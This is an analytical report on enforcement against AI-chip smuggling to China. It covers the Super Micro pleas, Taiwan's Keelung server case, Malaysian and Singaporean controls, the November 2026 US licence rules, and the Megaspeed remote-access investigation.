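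Testing 29 servers in a warehouse might take two engineers a week, since they would have to unpack, connect and start each machine. A rough budget would be $15,000 for their time, $8,000 for travel and $7,000 to hire a power supply. The total of $30,000 is about 0.005% of what 2,107 H100 servers would cost at Lui's alleged price. In a working data centre, the test would cost the operator about $700 in lost rent, assuming the 29 servers are out of use for an hour and each chip rents for $3 an hour.

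The practical obstacles are more serious than the price. Few warehouses can supply 10 kilowatts to a single machine without special wiring, and liquid-cooled servers can't run at full load without their cooling equipment. Data-centre operators won't want a foreign official's software on machines that hold customers' data, though they could restart an empty server for the test. An assembler can insist on a test more easily than BIS can, because it can make testing a condition of sale and refuse the next order if the customer objects.

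Even a perfect test, like any end-use check, can only confirm what is on site on the day of the visit. Detecting a later shipment to China would require repeated visits or an automated location check. But such a test would have made the alleged scheme much more expensive, because the smugglers would have had to keep real servers in Southeast Asia to show inspectors.

### The pleas and Super Micro's reply

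Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March indictment had charged each defendant with only three conspiracies, none of them to obstruct justice. Sun has an agreement with prosecutors, but they haven't disclosed whether he will testify against Liaw. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

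Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. If convicted, he faces up to 20 years in prison for the export conspiracy and up to five years for each of the other two counts. The court had set his trial for 2 November 2026. *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, reports that it opened that day, but this needs confirmation from a stronger source. Later in November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still said the allegations had not been established in court.

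Prosecutors have to prove that Liaw knew about the diversion and acted wilfully, and Sun's plea doesn't prove either. Their evidence includes Liaw's messages. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent him a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was very concerned. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun. A defence lawyer could say that anyone in the server trade would worry about such news. Testimony from Sun about what Liaw understood would be much harder to explain away.

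Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. On the day of the arrests, Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) noted that the indictment did not name the company. Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun, and Liaw resigned from the board the next day. A week later, chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the three men had deceived the company and broken its rules. He also promoted the head of trade compliance to acting chief compliance officer.

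Two independent directors then led an investigation, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners reporting directly to them, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 Super Micro announced that the investigation had found that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, as UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports. That finding does not cover Liaw, a former senior vice-president. Shareholders suing the company claim that a former chief growth officer must have known about the sales, according to Morales (2026) in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew about illicit*. The claim is unproven, and she is not one of the three people charged in March.

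In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were examining whether other firms had tried to smuggle Super Micro equipment into China, according to Berman's *Super Micro Extends DOJ-Probe Selloff as Nvidia, Nasdaq Slide*. The news site Semafor saw no sign of planned charges against Nvidia. Taiwan is prosecuting a separate case over Super Micro servers, and Singapore is investigating possible false declarations. On 13 November Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given investigators only limited cooperation. The company disputes this and says it has been responsive.

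## Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore: enforcement where servers are built and shipped through

A US officer who suspects that a warehouse in Southeast Asia is full of dummy servers can ask to look inside, but she needs the host country's consent to search it and can't seize the servers or arrest anyone. Local police and customs officers can do all three, but only under their own country's law. Taiwan and Singapore have both brought criminal cases over servers that sellers believed would stay with the declared user. Prosecutors in neither country charged anyone with exporting AI chips without a licence, because neither country had made that a crime.

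### BIS officers and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts export control officers to US embassies and consulates around the world. They carried out about 88% of its end-use checks in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Their numbers are small but growing. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 11, with no officer for dozens of countries. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July 2026 that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas, though that count may include other staff.

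| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers abroad | 11 (2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |
| End-use checks in a year | More than 1,400, in 60 countries (fiscal 2024) | 1,840, in 73 countries (fiscal 2025) | |
| Enforcement posts | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement budget | | $122 million (fiscal 2026) | $301 million |
| Total BIS budget | | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |

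If 11 officers made 88% of the 1,840 checks, each averaged about 147 that year, or roughly three a week. The checks covered all goods under the EAR, so only some could have involved AI chips. Kessler said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be orders of magnitude larger.

Nearly all the checks took place after delivery. BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year but made only 54 pre-licence checks, which vet a buyer before the goods leave. That is about one check for every 565 applications, so a licensing officer usually decides without anyone having visited the buyer.

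At the same pace, 65 officers could make about 9,500 checks a year. These checks would help most if some visits were long enough for someone to switch the servers on.

### The Keelung case

In May 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, detained three people on suspicion of falsifying export papers for Nvidia servers bound for China, Hong Kong and Macau. 張 reports in *踩美禁令紅線！3台人涉走私輝達高階AI伺服器赴中* that the prosecutors had received a tip. The authorities seized about 50 Super Micro servers worth some NT$10 million ($312,000) each and said at least one earlier shipment had reached China through Japan and Hong Kong, according to Particle.news' *Taiwan Detains Three Over Forged Exports of Supermicro Servers*.

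On 24 August the prosecutors indicted nine people, eight over the exports and the ninth for allegedly helping to siphon money out of a distributor. The order had grown to 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached Chinese buyers. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) sets out the prosecutors' account, which remains unproven.

The servers contained B300s, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100. Nvidia and Super Micro sell such servers only to buyers on an Nvidia whitelist. These buyers must document the end user and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, Nvidia and Super Micro staff must also inspect the site. Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer, allegedly got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means and claimed it would install the 130 servers in space rented from Chief Telecom, a data-centre company.

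Chief Telecom's site could not have run the servers. Nvidia rates its own B300 server at about 14 kilowatts, and at that rate they would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the site lacked the electricity and network capacity. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, whom the prosecutors identify only as Chang, allegedly told Nvidia that the required verification was complete, and Super Micro then agreed to the sale. Nvidia's inspection rule was sensible, but on the prosecutors' account it failed because Nvidia relied on a dishonest employee to apply it.

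Fifty of the servers went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to receive goods. The last 56 servers were also bound for Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them (Taipei Times, 2026).

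Prosecutors say that the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each. This is more likely to be profit than the full sale price, because he would otherwise have sold the servers for less than the reported value of the seized machines. If it is profit, Chinese buyers paid nearly twice the Taiwanese price.

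The indictment also weakens an explanation that Super Micro (2026) gave in May. The company said its sale to an authorised reseller had followed a rigorous review, and the case showed how hard it is to control goods after several resales. Two of the people prosecutors charged in August were sales managers at Super Micro's own Taiwan branch, and one had allegedly agreed to share the proceeds with the other. Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrests, and this account and the allegations may both be true.

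### What Taiwanese law did and did not cover

The eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery, both of which depend on deception. They allegedly betrayed their employers' interests and put false statements in business documents. Three people also face charges of aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's securities law, over false invoices allegedly used to take NT$39 million from the distributor, Albatron. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four of the defendants, including Chang.

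Exporting the servers to China was not a crime in Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, from October 2026, explains that Taiwanese officials could warn sellers about US rules but could prosecute them only for breaking other local laws. Someone who shipped the same servers to Shanghai with truthful papers would have violated the EAR but not committed forgery in Keelung.

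Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act punishes unlicensed exports of strategic high-tech goods with up to five years in prison if the goods go to a restricted area, and a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million if they go elsewhere. But for China, the government restricted only 12 items, mostly known for their use in chip factories, such as wafer-polishing machines. The head of the trade administration told legislators in June that the government had chosen them to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive edge, according to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*, a report by the news site 聯合新聞網 (2026).

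Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to the controlled list, but he gave no starting date. The change would make shipping them to China a crime under the existing act. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* puts the maximum fine at about $92,500, less than a third of the value of one seized server. The maximum prison term would be the same as the one prosecutors already want in the Keelung case, but they would no longer have to show that anyone lied.

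Legislators from the governing party have proposed a harsher amendment, with up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. It would also cover exporters who send goods to China through a third country and let courts confiscate the proceeds, according to 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*. The amendment was still a proposal when a legislative committee held a hearing on it on 2 November 2026. The economics ministry did not object. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, called it a declaration of policy that the authorities would struggle to enforce in full.

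The ministry's evidence at the hearing partly supports him. The ministry said that AI chips are small, valuable and extremely hard to stop at the border, and that many small Taiwanese firms had no internal export control programme. But 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？* reports that Taiwan has promised, under a trade agreement of February 2026, to keep its rules consistent with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule. If it does, a shipment that breaks US law will often break Taiwanese law too, and Taiwanese customs officers will have a duty to stop it even when its papers are accurate.

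### Malaysia: permits at the exit, no count at the entrance

Companies both build and run AI servers in Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* describes two manufacturers with plants in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company, has assembled server racks there since 2023 and made circuit boards since 2024. Super Micro's new lines in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of those racks may hold no AI chips, but if one in a hundred held four AI servers, the lines would produce 200 AI servers a month at full capacity, more than the entire Keelung order.

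Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export US-made or US-designed high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping any such item that isn't on Malaysia's list of strategic goods. AI chips were not on the list, and the trade ministry was still considering whether to add them.

The notice gives officials a month to look up the buyer or visit the warehouse, far longer than a customs officer gets at an airport. But it only works if the exporter admits to shipping AI chips, and an exporter willing to label a circuit board as an adapter won't send the notice. Malaysia also requires no licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Officials therefore can't tell from their own records how many should be in the country.

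On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, conceded in Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the importers.

In the longer term, he plans a disclosure law. On 12 November he announced that data centres would have to declare who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The digital ministry expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

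Import figures would be useful because Malaysia already has permits at the exit. For any operator, officials could compare the chips on site with

chips that should be there = chips brought in − chips sent out with a permit.

A shortfall would mean that chips had left without a permit or that the operator had moved them elsewhere in Malaysia. Officials would need serial numbers to find out which, and to check that the operator hadn't borrowed machines for the count. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites. A dealer who keeps servers in a warehouse might not have to declare anything, because the duty falls on data centres.

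A site's electricity use sets an upper limit on the number of AI chips it can be running. A site that draws one megawatt can't be running 130 B300 servers, whatever its operator has declared. Electricity use alone doesn't give an exact count, since a site drawing 20 megawatts could be running ordinary servers, and Tom's Hardware considers it virtually impossible to work out the number of AI chips this way.

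Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that data centre operators who rent out space and power may know little about who finally uses the machines, and that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. According to the national news agency Bernama, Johari said on 12 November that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them. Later in the month, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said he had yet to see documents proving that tenants had traded chips. He added that investigators would examine customs declarations and shipping manifests. Those records will help only if the exporters described the goods honestly.

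Malaysia's government also has money at stake. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved data-centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion, more than a third of all approved investment, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. But losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost Malaysia more than losing a few tenants, and The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the government has promised to tell data centres not to host companies that the United States has blacklisted.

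### Singapore: fraud against the server makers

Singapore came under suspicion partly because Nvidia billed far more sales there than it shipped there. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically arrived there, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Much of the difference came from goods that companies bought through Singapore and received in other countries. As a result, Singapore's police can often reach the person who signed for the servers even when the servers themselves are out of reach.

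Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025) reports that Singapore's foreign minister said the government follows export controls that countries agree on together, but has no legal obligation to enforce one country's unilateral rules. So when an anonymous tip led the police to a group of server buyers, prosecutors used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming with deceiving suppliers about who would use the servers.

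Wei ran a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors now allege that he, Woon and the finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly made similar claims to Super Micro about a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which was supposed to keep the servers and lease them out. In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies, and the police barred the sale of a S$55 million bungalow, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

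In November 2026, Singapore charged a fifth defendant, Shi Bingjie, with 41 counts of acquiring the proceeds of crime. Two companies where he held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions totalling more than $100 million, as Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports. Five people and six companies now face charges, and none has been convicted in the 21 months since the first charges. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

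At $100 million, the 917 servers cost about $109,000 each, well under half of the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server in California. Some may have had fewer or weaker chips, or none, since the authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether they stayed there.

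Fraud charges suit this kind of case because prosecutors have to prove that the buyer lied about the end user to get the goods, but don't have to trace a server to China, prove that it contained a restricted chip or interpret the EAR. Although end-user statements do little to stop a determined smuggler, they become the main evidence in a fraud case.

The weakness of treating these cases as fraud is that the supplier is the victim, and prosecutors need its emails, forms and witnesses. Singapore complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro in a separate investigation, of the cloud company Megaspeed, and said that its American counterparts had given limited help too. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said that Singapore had opened that investigation on its own in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS wanted to check servers there, according to CNA's *Singapore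 seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The two governments were apparently interested in the same company for about four months without telling each other. Fraud charges would also be hard to bring if the supplier's own staff had known the truth, as prosecutors in Keelung and Manhattan allege of some Super Micro employees.

### The licence requirement for five countries

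The United States has acted without waiting for these countries to change their laws. On 19 November 2026, it introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, based on a finding by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the risk of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent comes with a reporting duty for whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. Google would not need a licence to equip its own data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian competitor there would.

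The exemption is reasonable for a company like Google, which has a great deal to lose and runs its own machines. But an American headquarters is a much weaker test of honesty for companies in general. Hao Global had its headquarters in Texas, so it could have claimed the exemption for a shipment to Malaysia by saying the chips were for its own use there. The exporter's report would give BIS the company's name, but only after the seller had decided that no licence was necessary. BIS could narrow this gap by limiting the exemption to companies that have operated data centres for some years.

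If BIS extends the 2023 rule's presumption of approval to the five new countries, an ordinary bank in Singapore that needs a licence should get one. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that trustworthy entities would keep their access to American technology, as HeadTopics' *US Official Says Singapore Will Set Standard for Trusted AI Data Centres* reports. Johari expects American officials to look harder at data centres whose customers come from countries other than the United States.

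A licensing delay may matter as much as a refusal, because a chip buyer who has already rented a building for the chips pays rent while waiting. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, before these five countries came onto the list.

The United Arab Emirates is treated differently. According to Holland & Knight, an exception there applies only when every party to the transaction is pre-approved, so having an American parent company is not enough. BIS has been negotiating technology agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia that let them invest in advanced American chips under strict security conditions, which has given it a chance to examine the main buyers there individually. Approving companies by name takes more work than applying a rule about headquarters, but a smuggler can't qualify just by registering a company in the United States.

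Taiwan's economics ministry told its manufacturers that the American customer who places the order will apply for the licence, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級* (2026). That may be the usual arrangement for large contract orders. It would be poor advice for a company like Flying Tiger, which bought servers to resell, because the EAR place the duty on whoever moves the goods.

### Objections from governments and companies

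The main complaint in Singapore is unequal treatment. Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, observes that two companies in the same building could face different rules because their headquarters are in different countries. Singtel, the national telecoms company, can't claim the exemption, but it says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that it expects little effect, because its AI service has customers only in Singapore and it has already installed four of its planned six megawatts. The regional head of Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, thought the rule might give her firm an advantage.

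Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" for legitimate companies, and they have avoided attacking it, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation two weeks after the US government put the country on the list, which suggests the listing reflects the number of resellers there at least as much as any ill will by its government.

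Malaysia's objections are more practical. Its second finance minister said that the country would comply, but in late November the trade ministry had still not sent data centres an official notice because it was waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. Johari also argues that the United States should vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they are. That is reasonable, since Malaysian customs can hardly look for missing chips without knowing who bought them. BIS will now collect licence applications and reports on exempt sales, which together amount to much of the list he asked for, though confidentiality rules may limit what it can pass on.

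The economic cost looks modest so far. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. In that scenario, data-centre operations suffer six months of disruption and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

### Will the trade move elsewhere?

Lawful data centres will probably stay where they are. They need land, buildings and above all electricity, and Malaysia has already secured power for 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect the data centres' customers to change more than their location, with American cloud companies taking a larger share. RHB, another bank, expects orders for sites already under construction to remain largely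 intact for six to twelve months.

Diversion moves to another country more easily, because it needs little more than a company registration, a warehouse and a freight forwarder. If an eight-chip server weighs 150 kilograms and air freight costs $10 a kilogram, sending it through one more country costs $1,500. That is about 0.5% of what each of the seized Keelung servers was worth, so the extra risk of discovery matters far more to a smuggler than the freight bill.

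The Keelung routes are consistent with this. About two-thirds of the servers that allegedly reached China went through Indonesia, which is now on the US licensing list but wasn't then, and which had drawn much less attention than Malaysia or Singapore. That doesn't prove that Malaysia's permit rule pushed the trade to Indonesia, since the defendants may simply have had contacts there. But the same group was also using Japan, which is not on the list, and its last shipment, of 56 servers, was bound there when customs stopped it.

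BIS can keep requiring licences for more countries, but each addition means more applications from honest buyers to an agency that already has more cases than it can handle. It would make more sense to add a country when investigators find a pattern of diversion there, and otherwise to help its customs service find the goods. Taiwanese officers stopped the 56 servers before Taiwan had made the export a crime.

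Taiwan is not on the licensing list. In the Keelung case, the false papers listed a data centre in Taiwan, rather than one in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, as the place where the servers would run.

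## Megaspeed and remote access: checking who the customer is

Alan Hsu told Lenovo that his first boards were for an American end user, and the Keelung defendants allegedly named a data centre that could not have run their servers. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware under its own name. It calls itself an Nvidia partner on its website, and Bloomberg described it as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Nvidia therefore knew who the buyer was, but it is much less clear who controlled the company, who used the chips and whether all of them stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

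US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies it, and nobody has proved it.

### From a game company's offshore unit to $13.3 billion of contracts

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that Megaspeed's parent company is now Swiftdata, but that BIS still lists 7Road International as one of its aliases. In October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

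If 7Road still controlled Megaspeed on 17 November 2023, when the headquarters test took effect, later sales to Megaspeed needed licences. If 7Road had really sold the company by then, an ordinary purchase for a data centre in Malaysia did not need one.

Job titles are a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Alice Huang was its managing director from March to November 2023. Shilov describes her as leading it in 2024, when she committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025, but did not answer the newspaper's question about her role before then. An exporter who checked only a list of current directors in 2024 would probably not have found her name.

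Estimates of Megaspeed's business run from $2 billion to $13.3 billion because they measure different things. The lowest is the 2024 commitment. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported through affiliates between its founding and November 2025. The highest comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained, covering 110 transactions in 2024 and 2025. According to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026), that total includes advance payments, loans and supplementary agreements, so some hardware may appear in it more than once. Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

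Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power. Such an agreement would let a customer use chips in someone else's data centre.

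Dividing the sums by the number of systems gives about $3.45 million per system in both entries. That is roughly the price of a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and about twelve times what Greg Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server. The matching figures suggest that the deposit covered the full cost of the hardware. If so, Megaspeed would have owned the machines on paper while Alibaba's subsidiary paid for them. This could have an ordinary commercial reason, since few companies would spend billions on equipment for one customer without financial security. But it would leave little difference between renting the chips and buying them.

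### What Nvidia knew and checked

Commerce Department officials opened their inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

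Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped the sales after staff could not get access to inspect some of the shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia says its visits to Megaspeed's sites found no evidence of diversion. Huang said Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had.

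Teter's decision was sound. A customer's refusal to let its supplier look inside a box is a red flag, and Nvidia acted without waiting for proof of a crime. The clean site visits are weaker evidence, because visitors to a working data centre see only the machines that are there, and the boxes they can't open are the ones most likely to matter. Nvidia could make its finding more convincing by publishing the number of chips sold to Megaspeed that its staff had matched by serial number.

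Huang had been more definite in public, telling Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren read this back to him, he replied that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024", but he couldn't recall when he learned of the no-sell decision and said he had heard the details behind it only that week. By his own account, he may have spoken to Bloomberg without knowing that his general counsel had cut off a major customer five months earlier.

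Huang also blamed a complicated supply chain, saying the smuggled chips had passed to "our customers' customers' customer". That explanation fits Hao Global's sales reasonably well, but it is less convincing for Megaspeed, which says it is one of Nvidia's official cloud partners and which Nvidia was able to visit.

It is also unclear who was responsible for the vetting. Four members of Congress questioned Huang and Teter in private that week. One of them, Gregory Meeks, said Huang had named Teter as the person really in charge of export compliance, but Teter had denied it, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Teter knew Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government in detail, but found the resulting controls weak. These are the politicians'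 versions of what was said.

The vetting also lacked independence from Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and he told the senators that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or to the government. He denied giving her sensitive company information. No public evidence shows that he interfered, and the one known decision went against Megaspeed. But the undisclosed relationship makes it hard for Nvidia's compliance department to assure outsiders that it judged Megaspeed impartially. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

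### The Entity List, seventeen months later

BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. A finding of risk needs much less evidence than a conviction. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to review its conduct and inventory its chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

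The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia privately decided to stop selling to it. During that time, a server maker or reseller could check the list and find nothing about Megaspeed. Bloomberg's import total doesn't show how much hardware arrived after Nvidia stopped selling, because it is a single figure for 2023 to November 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised both the Commerce Department's delay and Nvidia's vetting. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. A supplier's refusal to sell would do more good if the supplier had to report it to BIS and BIS could warn others quickly.

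The listing's reach is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that it omits the footnote BIS often uses to extend a ban to foreign-made goods, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS is probably right about the chips, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already applies worldwide. The omission could matter more for other foreign-made equipment data centres need. The listing restricts new supplies but doesn't require Megaspeed to switch off the chips it already has.

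### How remote access works

A Chinese company can benefit from a chip without receiving it. Its engineers can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, connect from Hangzhou, upload training data, train a model and download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. Stored at eight bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about an hour and a half.

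None of this requires a false label. The servers stay in the declared building, their serial numbers match the file, and an inspector who runs a test workload will find real chips. Location software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't help either, because the chips never move. The US also doesn't restrict bringing the finished model to China, because the November 2026 rule removed the code that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, as Holland & Knight notes.

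The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit line would take at least a week. If each server held eight H100s, the company could use about 2,400 chips.

In November 2025 the same newspaper described an arrangement in Jakarta in which Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for around $100 million. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use them. That is about $3.1 million a rack, which supports reading Megaspeed's "systems" as racks.

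Most lawyers would have considered both arrangements lawful at the time, as long as the Chinese customer was not on the Entity List and was not working for military intelligence or on weapons of mass destruction. Because renting was so widely accepted, there was less reason to smuggle. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently supply the computing power legally from a nearby country.

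The same reasoning covers the Apex contracts if Megaspeed was independent and Apex was renting capacity from it, but it would not cover hardware that Apex bought for itself, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. The internal documents don't show whether any Chinese company used the chips remotely.

### Section 744.24

The November 2026 rule added a control on data centres to the EAR, section 744.24. A seller needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will let companies from Macau or a D:5 country use more than 12 million TPP. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22. No licence exception applies unless BIS says so, and BIS judges applications case by case. The seller's duty arises when it ships the chips. If the data centre takes on a Chinese customer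 later, its owner or operator must get the licence.

At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or about 750 in round numbers. Newer chips reach it sooner. A Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack has a TPP of about 40,000, so one rack has about 2.9 million and the fifth rack crosses the line. The 440 systems in the Megaspeed order, if they were racks of this kind, would come to about 1.27 billion TPP, more than a hundred times the threshold.

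The threshold seems reasonable because a company below it can still do serious research but would be slow to compete at the frontier. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links. The same run would take about five months on 750 H100s. V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a developer that needs five months for each attempt will have trouble catching up.

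**Linked data centres.** The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones combined. Sites count as linked if their networks let them work as a single pool, for example by sharing workloads. Without this rule, an operator could stay below the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Ten operators with unconnected sites could still each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but the company could use them to run finished models or many small experiments.

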